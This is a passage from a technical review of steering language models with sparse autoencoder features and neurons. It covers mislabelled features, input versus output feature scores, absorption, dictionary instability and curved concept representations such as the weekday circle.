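| "references to coffee" | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" | Turned down, it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography | Turned down, it removed the word "exposure" from a passage on photography |
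| "references to pigeons and airborne topics" | "Racing Pigeon", among others | Turned up, it changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin |

The "coffin" and "exposure" features have bad labels, but anyone who knew what activates them could have predicted the effect of steering with them. Examining the activating text more closely would fix those labels, though it would not help with the pigeon feature, which produced a robin at all three strengths tried. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis at a strength of 2, so a test at only the lower strength would have wrongly suggested that the feature could not steer the model to tennis.

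Labels are also a poor way to choose between similar features. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across the 32 layers whose labels mention coffee. Three of them had the same label but were active on different words and steered the model differently. For each of the five coffee features in layer 18, the team wrote a list of ten terms that suited its label. Only two of the five lists activated their own feature more than the other four features. The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison".

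Ronge and colleagues chose their cases by hand, so the cases show that labels can fail but not how often they do. Some quite abstract features behaved as labelled. For example, a feature labelled as regret, mourning and sadness made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a sad story.

### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a real case close to the peanut example. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, a feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary". Steering with it at low and medium strengths had no useful effect on how the model continued "She saw a". At high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". With a feature in layer 22, the model produced a sentence at a suitable strength about a girl in a crowd whose hair was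 a mess, and at high strength it just repeated "hair".

Arad and colleagues call the first an input feature, because it mainly detects something in the text, and the second an output feature, because it mainly promotes certain words. They measure each role with a score. Both scores use a list of 20 tokens, $\ell_i$, that the feature's decoder vector $w_i$ would favour if it went straight to the model's output:

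$$\ell_i = \text{the 20 highest-scoring tokens in } W_U^\top\,\mathrm{LN}(w_i)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for every token, and LN is the rescaling step before it. The logit lens applies both directly to the vector, leaving out everything the layers in between would do to it.

The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature. From each of 20 to 100 sentences, Arad and colleagues take the token on which the feature is most active. These tokens form the set $T$, and the score is the share of them that are on the list:

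$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in \ell_i\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. The model receives the neutral prompt "In my experience," and the feature's level goes up by ten times the level of the most active feature. Of the 20 tokens on the list, the score uses the one that the model now ranks highest:

$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

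Here $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank among all tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, which means the model gave about 81% of its probability to one of the feature's own tokens. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The unsteered term is close to zero on a neutral prompt, so computing the output score takes only one run of the model per feature.

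The team scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 features in all. Most scored high on one measure and near zero on the other. Input features dominated the first half of the layers, and output features dominated the last third. Features from the layers in between usually scored low on both measures. The few features that scored high on both tended to promote words that go with the detected word instead of the word itself. For example, turning up a "contact" feature filled the text with "lenses".

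To test whether the output score predicts good steering, Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in short steered continuations. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random did not significantly improve the average. The test is somewhat circular because the count and the score rely on the same list of tokens.

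AXBENCH is a fairer test because a language model judges whether the text contains the concept. On the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score by 86% at layer 20 (from 0.293 to 0.546) and by 21% at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered features with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published for the benchmark, rather than with their own unfiltered runs.

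The filter also changes which concepts the average covers, because AXBENCH pairs each concept with a particular feature and discarding the feature discards the concept. Filtering reliably identifies features that will probably not work, but the user still has to find another feature for the same concept.

A filter based on 20 tokens may also reject useful features, because a concept such as formality or regret can shape a whole passage without making any particular word likely. This may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about layers. Ronge and colleagues read the steered text and found that features in the middle layers of Llama worked best, while late ones had little influence. In the AXBENCH test, the filtered features from layer 20 of the model's 42 also scored higher than those from layer 31.

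Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole dictionaries and found only a weak rank correlation (about 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings) between how well their features could be described and how well those features steered the model. They propose selecting features by how much amplifying them changes the model's next-token probabilities, without a fixed list of tokens. This improved steering in three models by 52.52% over selection by output score.

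### Testing a label at several strengths

A feature's label can be incomplete even if one steering test succeeds. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, propose testing each label on a grid. The columns are positive and negative steering strengths, and the rows are the feature alone, the feature together with related ones, and random directions that change the activation by the same amount.

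Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Its label was "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on phrases in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions. They asked the model eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", collected 12 answers to each at every strength, and counted the answers with a disclaimer:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
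|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", even though the label suggests that turning the feature up should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. But only 12 of the 96 answers at this setting were free of heavily repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

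A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner text, with almost 90% of answers free of heavy repetition at a strength of −200. At that strength, disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen take this as their clearest evidence that a label can miss part of what a direction does. A reader could correctly predict from the label that turning the feature down would reduce disclaimers, but not that it would also produce the "we" voice.

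In Qwen, turning down the disclaimer feature, a philosophy-of-mind feature or a feature for wonder to −500 on its own did not harm unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe. When all three were at −500 together, some recipes kept their layout but contained meaningless codes instead of ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions of matching size and none of 360 with five other sets of three features. The features' labels gave no reason to expect an effect on recipes.

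Turning down a single feature can also cause harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing so at a strength matched to the three features together produced broken text in 12.5% of unrelated tasks, compared with 20.8% for the three together and none for random directions. The samples were so few that the difference between one feature and three may be due to chance.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not estimate how common misleading labels are. They screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further convincing case, but Qwen's text was already repetitive at the strengths that changed its style, so the screen could hardly have found one. They also based their labels on the models' own answers to a small set of prompts, and labels based on a large and varied collection of text might have been more complete. Their grid also shows that automatic checks can miss damage to steered text. In some conditions, standard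 detectors, which look for looping words and very short answers, flagged no broken text even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

### Concepts and functions

A feature that works on one prompt may do something different on the next. Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder vector, but later layers combine that change with the rest of the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effect on the output varies. They removed a feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active, recorded the change $\Delta^{(i)}$ in the scores of all tokens in each context $i$, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

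$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos\big(\Delta^{(i)},\Delta^{(k)}\big)$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature pushes the output the same way every time.

Hoang and colleagues expected the answer to depend on the feature's role. Some features, which they call value-like, represent a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city belongs to. Others, which they call pointer-like, help with an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. Suppose that removing a copying feature lowers the score of "apple" by 2 when the word to copy is "apple", and lowers the score of "car" by 2 when it is "car". Counting only these two tokens, the changes are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and their cosine similarity is 0. No single direction in the output describes the feature's effect, even though it does the same job in both contexts.

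The experiments used three types of dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. To find value-like features, the team looked for those that could change the model's answer about a city's country, for example from France to Japan in a question about Paris, without changing its answers about other facts. To find pointer-like features, it kept those active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying, applying made-up rules and translating words from examples. Translation fits this group only partly, because the answers also depend on vocabulary the model learned in training.

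The pointer-like features were important. In one dictionary, removing nine of them reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task in which the prompt assigns labels to random words. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. But only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features selected across all tasks and dictionaries had one consistent direction of effect. Most of the others had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns tested.

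Value-like features did not do much better by this standard. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. In one dictionary, 14% had effects confined to a few directions, as did 30% and 36% in the other two. Removing a "France" feature might favour other countries on one prompt and shift the language or grammar on another.

More than 25 of these features may still work for steering. The team removed features at their normal levels, whereas steering usually amplifies them well beyond that, which may make the effect more uniform. The measure also covers the whole vocabulary, so two changes can look different even if both make "France" less likely. The results are most discouraging for operations such as copying. A fixed vector can hardly specify which word to copy, so an intervention on such an operation probably has to depend on the prompt.

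### Selecting a group of features

Many methods combine a large number of features instead of using one. They rank all features by a statistic, such as the difference in average activity between texts with and without the wanted behaviour, then add up the decoder vectors of the top $k$, weighted by each feature's average activity. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four such rankings on three tasks: reducing toxicity, changing sentiment and handling conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge. As $k$ rose from 100 to 1,500, success usually increased quickly at first, then levelled off or fell, so the extra features were useless or harmful.

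Liu and colleagues suspected that the rankings also miss useful features, because a dictionary may split one concept into several similar features of which only some rank highly. Their method picks features in rank order, and with each one it also picks the few features whose decoder vectors are most similar. It draws these neighbours from a pool somewhat larger than $k$ and stops when it has $k$ features in total. It multiplies each neighbour's weight by the neighbour's cosine similarity to the closest feature picked by rank.

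The method improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Most gains were small, with a median of about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on toxicity in Llama, where success with the difference-in-averages ranking rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, 11 of 12 combinations improved. Fluency barely changed.

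The neighbours seem to matter, because replacing them with random features from the same pool gave worse results. It is less clear whether they help by reuniting a split concept. For the toxicity task, the neighbours of a feature for "expressions of strong frustration or anger" included one for profanity, with a similarity of 0.20. But a feature about differing perspectives in relationships had a seemingly unrelated neighbour about programming errors, with a similarity of 0.44. Liu and colleagues calculate that similarities above 0.24 are very unlikely to arise by chance, yet the profanity neighbour falls below that value and the programming one is well above it. Either similar vectors do not always have similar meanings, or some of the automatic labels are wrong.

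### Neurons as an alternative

All these methods assume that a trained dictionary is a better place to look than the model's own neurons. A neuron here is one of the internal units of an MLP module. Each neuron $j$ computes an activation $a_j$ and adds a fixed output vector $v_j$ to the residual stream in proportion to it:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j(h)\,v_j$$

Every neuron therefore comes with a vector that someone could steer with, and no one has to train anything to get it.

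Researchers had largely given up on neurons as units of analysis because many of them respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concludes that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence, and blames design flaws in that image model and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

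In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP modules. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen modules and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. This suggests that few neurons matter for any one token.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same limit on the error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. A person trying to follow the computation for one token in a large model would therefore have many more neurons to read, even if each one were clear.

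Also in November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron responds to both software and scripture, but it has only one output. Its automatic label, which describes when it is active, does not mention "John". Labels based on activating text therefore fail for neurons in much the same way as they do for SAE features.

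In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that the output vectors of selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons may therefore be a convenient source of candidates, especially for a model that has no public dictionary. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using the passages that activate each one, its automatic description and a readout of its output vector. As with dictionary features, a candidate's output needs to be checked as well as its input.

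Even when a neuron has a clear meaning, steering with it may not be selective. A neuron normally adds its vector only in contexts that activate it, whereas steering typically adds the vector everywhere and at greater strength. Changing one neuron also may not be enough. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A layer in a typical transformer has several times more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so strong steering with one neuron's vector can interfere with others, just as it can with overlapping concept directions.

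## Checking whether a concept is spread over many features

A concept may be spread over several sparse autoencoder features, either because of how the autoencoders learn or because of the shape of the concept itself. Looking for the best feature for a concept assumes that the dictionary has a single feature for it.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had two features for tokens that start with the letter L, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. Someone who found and removed only the capital-letter feature would not affect "lion".

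Chanin and colleagues use a $k$-sparse probe to count the features a concept needs. They first train a linear classifier on all feature levels, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They then train a new classifier on only the $k$ features with the largest weights and score it with F1, which is 1 if the classifier finds every case and raises no false alarms. They count a split whenever one more feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. From $k=1$ to $k=2$, the score rose sharply for L but hardly changed for N.

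Absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary, a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on the word "short". A feature for "short" was active there instead, and its decoder vector contained some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with that direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other feature did. The damage disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's vector.

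The sparsity penalty $\sum_i z_i\|w_i\|$ explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and everything else about "short" is (0, 1), so the word produces the activation (1, 1). Two separate features, each active at level 1, can reconstruct it with a penalty of 2. A single feature with the decoder vector (1, 1) reconstructs it just as well with a penalty of only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Training therefore favours the single feature, as long as the general "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". An encoder vector of (1, −1) makes the general feature behave this way, because its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1).

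Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption with four artificial concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

Absorption affects removal more than amplification. In the example, the general feature still has the correct decoder vector, (1, 0), so adding that vector strengthens "starts with S" as intended. Clamping the feature to zero has no effect on "short", because the feature is already off for that word. Suppressing a harmful concept this way could miss the cases that have their own features.

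### Dictionaries that change with size and seed

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of eight sizes for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest, where a close match is a feature whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. One of the 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding such unmatched features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. Adding features with a close match tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice.

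Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. Six features can represent three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, activates only one per object, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It rewrote each vector as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The sums explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder vectors, but turning up the Einstein feature probably also strengthens some of the concepts it broke down into. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose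 and recommend trying several.

Even at a fixed size, the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for these weights. They matched features across each pair and counted a match as shared if both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared in dictionaries of about 32,000 for Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight.

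Some features that appeared in one training run but not another had accurate labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Failing to find a feature in one autoencoder's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The random seed mattered less for autoencoders that penalise feature activations than for those that keep only the $k$ largest activations.

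The features that change between runs seem less important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing unstable features did less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. The labels of unstable features also referred to word fragments much more often. Gerasimov and colleagues then built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most across runs, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. A user with several dictionaries for the same layer could prefer features that appear in most of them.

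### Concepts on a circle

Some concepts cannot be represented by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a multi-dimensional representation as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A representation of places by latitude and longitude is reducible if the two vary independently. Points on a circle are irreducible because one coordinate restricts the other and both are usually nonzero.

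Engels and colleagues looked for such representations by grouping SAE features with similar decoder vectors and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The days and months also formed ordered circles in Mistral 7B, another open model.

A weekday circle shows what goes wrong when someone steers with a fixed direction. Put the seven days at equal distances on a circle of radius 1, with Wednesday at (1, 0), Thursday at (0.62, 0.78) and Friday at (−0.22, 0.97). The vector from Wednesday to Thursday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it twice gives

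$$(1, 0) + 2 \times (-0.38, 0.78) = (0.24, 1.56)$$

This point has length 1.58, so it lies well outside the circle and is not Friday. Increasing the steering strength does not help. As the strength grows, the result's angle from Wednesday approaches 116°. Friday is at 103° and Saturday at 154°, so no strength makes the result point at Saturday.

The same vector that moves Wednesday one day forward moves Sunday one day back. Sunday is at (−0.90, −0.43), and adding the vector gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Saturday at (−0.90, 0.43).

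Averaging over all the days makes matters worse. The seven steps from each day to the next lead back to the start, so they add up to zero, and difference-in-means finds no vector for "one day later". A rotation by 51.4° works for every day:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & -0.78 \\ 0.78 & 0.62 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

Curvature is therefore a problem for directions from labelled examples as well as for SAE features.

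### Concept manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to curved concepts. A manifold here is a smooth shape with few dimensions, such as a curve or a surface. In their model, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is a sum of points on several such shapes:

$$h = \sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

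$S$ is the small set of concepts present in the text, $m_i$ is a position on the shape for concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position to a point in activation space. For "a warm Wednesday", one term would give the temperature and another the day. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the model as a working assumption, without claiming that real networks satisfy it.

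They say that a dictionary captures a concept if one small, fixed group of features $S^*$ can reconstruct every point on its shape:

$$\Big\|h_m - \sum_{i\in S^*} z_i(h_m)\,w_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } m$$

Here $h_m$ is the activation at point $m$, and $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the level and decoder vector of feature $i$. The group may have at most $k$ features, where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the flat space that contains the shape. For a circle, $k$ is 2.

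Their theorem guarantees capture under three conditions. Some $k$ decoder vectors must span exactly the space that contains the shape. The cosine similarity between any two decoder vectors in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/3 for a circle. The autoencoder must also reconstruct the shape with a small error. Those $k$ vectors then reconstruct every point of the shape to within a constant multiple of that error.

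These conditions are hard to meet. For example, two of Liu and colleagues' neighbouring features had a similarity of 0.44, which is too high for a circle. The theorem also assumes that an idealised search, rather than the trained encoder, finds the right feature levels. That search can use negative levels, which a standard sparse autoencoder cannot. With non-negative levels, two features can reach only a wedge of the plane, so a full circle around the origin needs at least three features.

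When a dictionary does not capture a concept, its features tile the shape, each covering a part of it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling, shattering and dilution:

| Regime | Features that represent the concept | Possible features for weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A small group, active together at every point | Coordinates on the circle |
| Shattering | Many features, each active in its own region | One feature for each day |
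| Dilution | Many overlapping features, several active at each point | Twenty features, each active on a few neighbouring days |

The training loss can favour spreading a concept over many features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that covering the circle with more features, each active less often, slightly lowered the loss.

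Bhalla and colleagues tested the three regimes on artificial data. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space, and made each data point by adding points from four shapes. They then trained autoencoders with 512 features, keeping between 3 and 25 active. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active features. Unrelated shapes shared features and each shape was shattered when fewer were active, while redundant features were active at every point when more were, as in dilution.

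Bhalla and colleagues then studied layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using five types of autoencoder and concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekday and year. For each concept, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions the concept occupied, so none of the autoencoders captured the concepts compactly. Some of the year features tracked the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others indicated the decade. They conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

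### Finding the group

If a concept is spread over many features, steering with the whole group requires finding its members. Simple correlation is a poor guide, because two features can be active together just because their topics often occur in the same text. Bhalla and colleagues instead fit an Ising model, a tool from physics for interacting on–off units:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big)$$

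Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and $b_i$ accounts for how often it is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ are linked after accounting for the other features. It is positive for features that are active together and negative for features that exclude each other. Either kind of link suggests that the two features belong to the same concept. For example, features for Wednesday and Thursday would rarely be active on the same token, but both belong to the concept of days of the week.

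On the artificial data, the couplings recovered the correct groups. On Llama, Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature and compared five ways of grouping them. The couplings and a simpler measure, how often one feature is active when another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Similarity between decoder vectors did not separate them as clearly, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find the weekday circle. Neighbour-based methods such as Liu and colleagues' may therefore miss parts of a concept.

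The method was also run on a whole dictionary, where it recovered groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, as well as an unexpected group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call such recovery "possible but unreliable", because features that respond to several things obscure the pattern.

### Steering along a path

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether these shapes affect the model's output. They gave Llama a sentence stating a temperature and ending in "which is", then moved the activation from the average for one temperature range to the average for the next. The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. The intervention used average activations, not SAE features, so it does not show that turning up a recovered group of features would work.

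Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared such a path with a straight line. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer. They then replaced the activation with points along a smooth curve through these averages, or with points on the straight line between two of them. At each point, they measured how far the model's answer probabilities $p$ were from the nearest set of probabilities $q$ on a curve fitted to its normal outputs:

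$$d(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

This distance is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The totals along each path were:

| Concept | Straight line | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved path did 2.8 times better than the straight line. Along the straight line, probability often jumped between days that are not neighbours. This may be because the line passes near the centre of the weekday circle, where the activation does not clearly indicate any day. For example, the midpoint between Wednesday and Saturday is (0.05, 0.22).

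The straight and curved paths start and end at the same activations, so someone who only wants the model to say "Saturday" instead of "Wednesday" can subtract the average activation for "Wednesday" from the average for "Saturday" and add the result. The curve matters when someone wants an intermediate value, such as a slightly higher age, or does not know where the activation starts.

Two other studies found similar problems with fixed directions. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steered a model whose predictions for a number followed a bell curve. Their steering direction was the difference between the model's average activations for a curve centred on 300 and for one centred on 700. When steering in this direction moved the centre to 500, the predictions were too spread out, whereas steering along the curved path kept their spread about right. *Curveball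 Steering* (2026) reports that the best steering vector varies between regions of the same dataset's activations. Its method takes equal steps in a curved coordinate system and converts them back into changes to the activation, so the change depends on the starting activation.

### Are the days a circle or seven points?

Researchers fit the curve between two average activations, and the model may never use the points on it. Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday's activation towards the previous day, which suggested that the circle of weekdays represents time continuously. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states.

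Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. The change was smoother at layer 28, which Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Gupta and colleagues think this is because a late layer is so close to the output that changes there pass almost directly into the word scores.

They also tested whether the model represents anything between the days. Changing the time of day shifted activations by at most 6.3°, and phrases about the weather shifted them by a similar amount, while neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction for early versus late, outside the plane of the circle, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. When a sentence was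 ambiguous between two days, its activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along the edge.

If this is right, one feature per day accurately describes weekdays, and "shattering" is too negative a word for it. Gupta and colleagues studied only weekdays, which are inherently discrete, and left concepts such as colour for later work. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a state the model actually uses.

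A circular arrangement also does not show how the model computes with a concept. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked what month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using its general mechanism for addition, and then converts 14 to February, although it could in principle rotate around the circle of months. An intervention on the circle may therefore change which month the model names without changing how it does the addition.

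### How much does geometry explain?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved concepts explain three known problems with sparse autoencoders: features that change between runs, unreliable steering with single features, and misleading labels. The evidence for the first is the strongest. If a concept's values are spread evenly around a circle, rotating all the features that tile it by the same angle would not change the loss, so different runs should give different features that cover the same region. Consistent with this, when they compared dictionaries on a single concept, the individual decoder vectors matched poorly, but the features together arranged the concept's values in much the same way.

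Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. But that region's effective dimension is about 60% that of the whole space, far more than any one circle needs. They also reproduced the effect with artificial concepts confined to a low-dimensional region, so curvature may not be necessary to produce it. Many of their unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words, which don't obviously vary along a smooth scale.

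The theory predicts that steering with a group of features or along a path will work better than steering with a single feature. The weekday arithmetic shows how a single feature could fail, and Wurgaft and colleagues' results support the advantage of a path over a straight line. But neither they nor Bhalla and colleagues compared a single SAE feature with its recovered group, so the group's advantage remains a conjecture. Single features can also fail for reasons unrelated to curvature, as the "primary" feature in Gemma did.

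The claim about labels is plausible for a feature that covers one part of a scale, such as years ending in a certain digit. Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether labels for whole groups would be more accurate. Curvature does not explain errors such as the "coffee" label on the "coff" feature.

### Comparing a feature, a group and a path

Before steering, a user can count how many features a probe needs to detect the concept and compare that probe with an ordinary linear probe on the full activation. If the full probe detects the concept in texts where all the selected features are inactive, absorption is a likely cause. Chanin and colleagues confirm absorption by removing features one at a time to see whether a more specific feature represents the concept. Their count of absorption cases is probably too low, because it misses cases where several features represent the concept together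 or where the general feature is only weakly active.

A probe shows how many features are needed to read a concept, which may differ from the number needed to change it. The user therefore has to compare interventions as well. Suppose that a dictionary has one feature per weekday, with decoder vectors pointing at the days on the circle, and that someone wants to change Wednesday to Friday:

| Intervention | Result | Length | Nearest day |
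|---|---|---|---|
| Turn up the Friday feature by 1 | (0.78, 0.97) | 1.25 | Thursday |
| Add the Wednesday-to-Thursday vector twice | (0.24, 1.56) | 1.58 | Friday |
| Clamp Wednesday to 0 and Friday to 1 | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1 | Friday |
| Rotate by two days | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1 | Friday |

The Friday feature points at the right day, but turning it up leaves the Wednesday feature active, and the two together point at Thursday. Turning the Wednesday feature down at the same time fixes this without steering along a curve. Rotation gives the same result here, and it also works from other days without our having to find out first which feature is active.

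A fair comparison in a real model would test several starting values of the concept, since a vector that works when starting from Wednesday may fail when starting from Sunday. It would also test intermediate points and both an early and a late layer. If a group of features steers better than a single feature, the concept is probably spread over several features. If a curved path does better than a straight line only at intermediate points, the straight line is good enough for anyone who needs only the endpoints. Building a path requires labelled examples of many values in a known order, which are easy to get for ages and temperatures but much harder for a concept such as regret.

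## Working with concepts that have no human name

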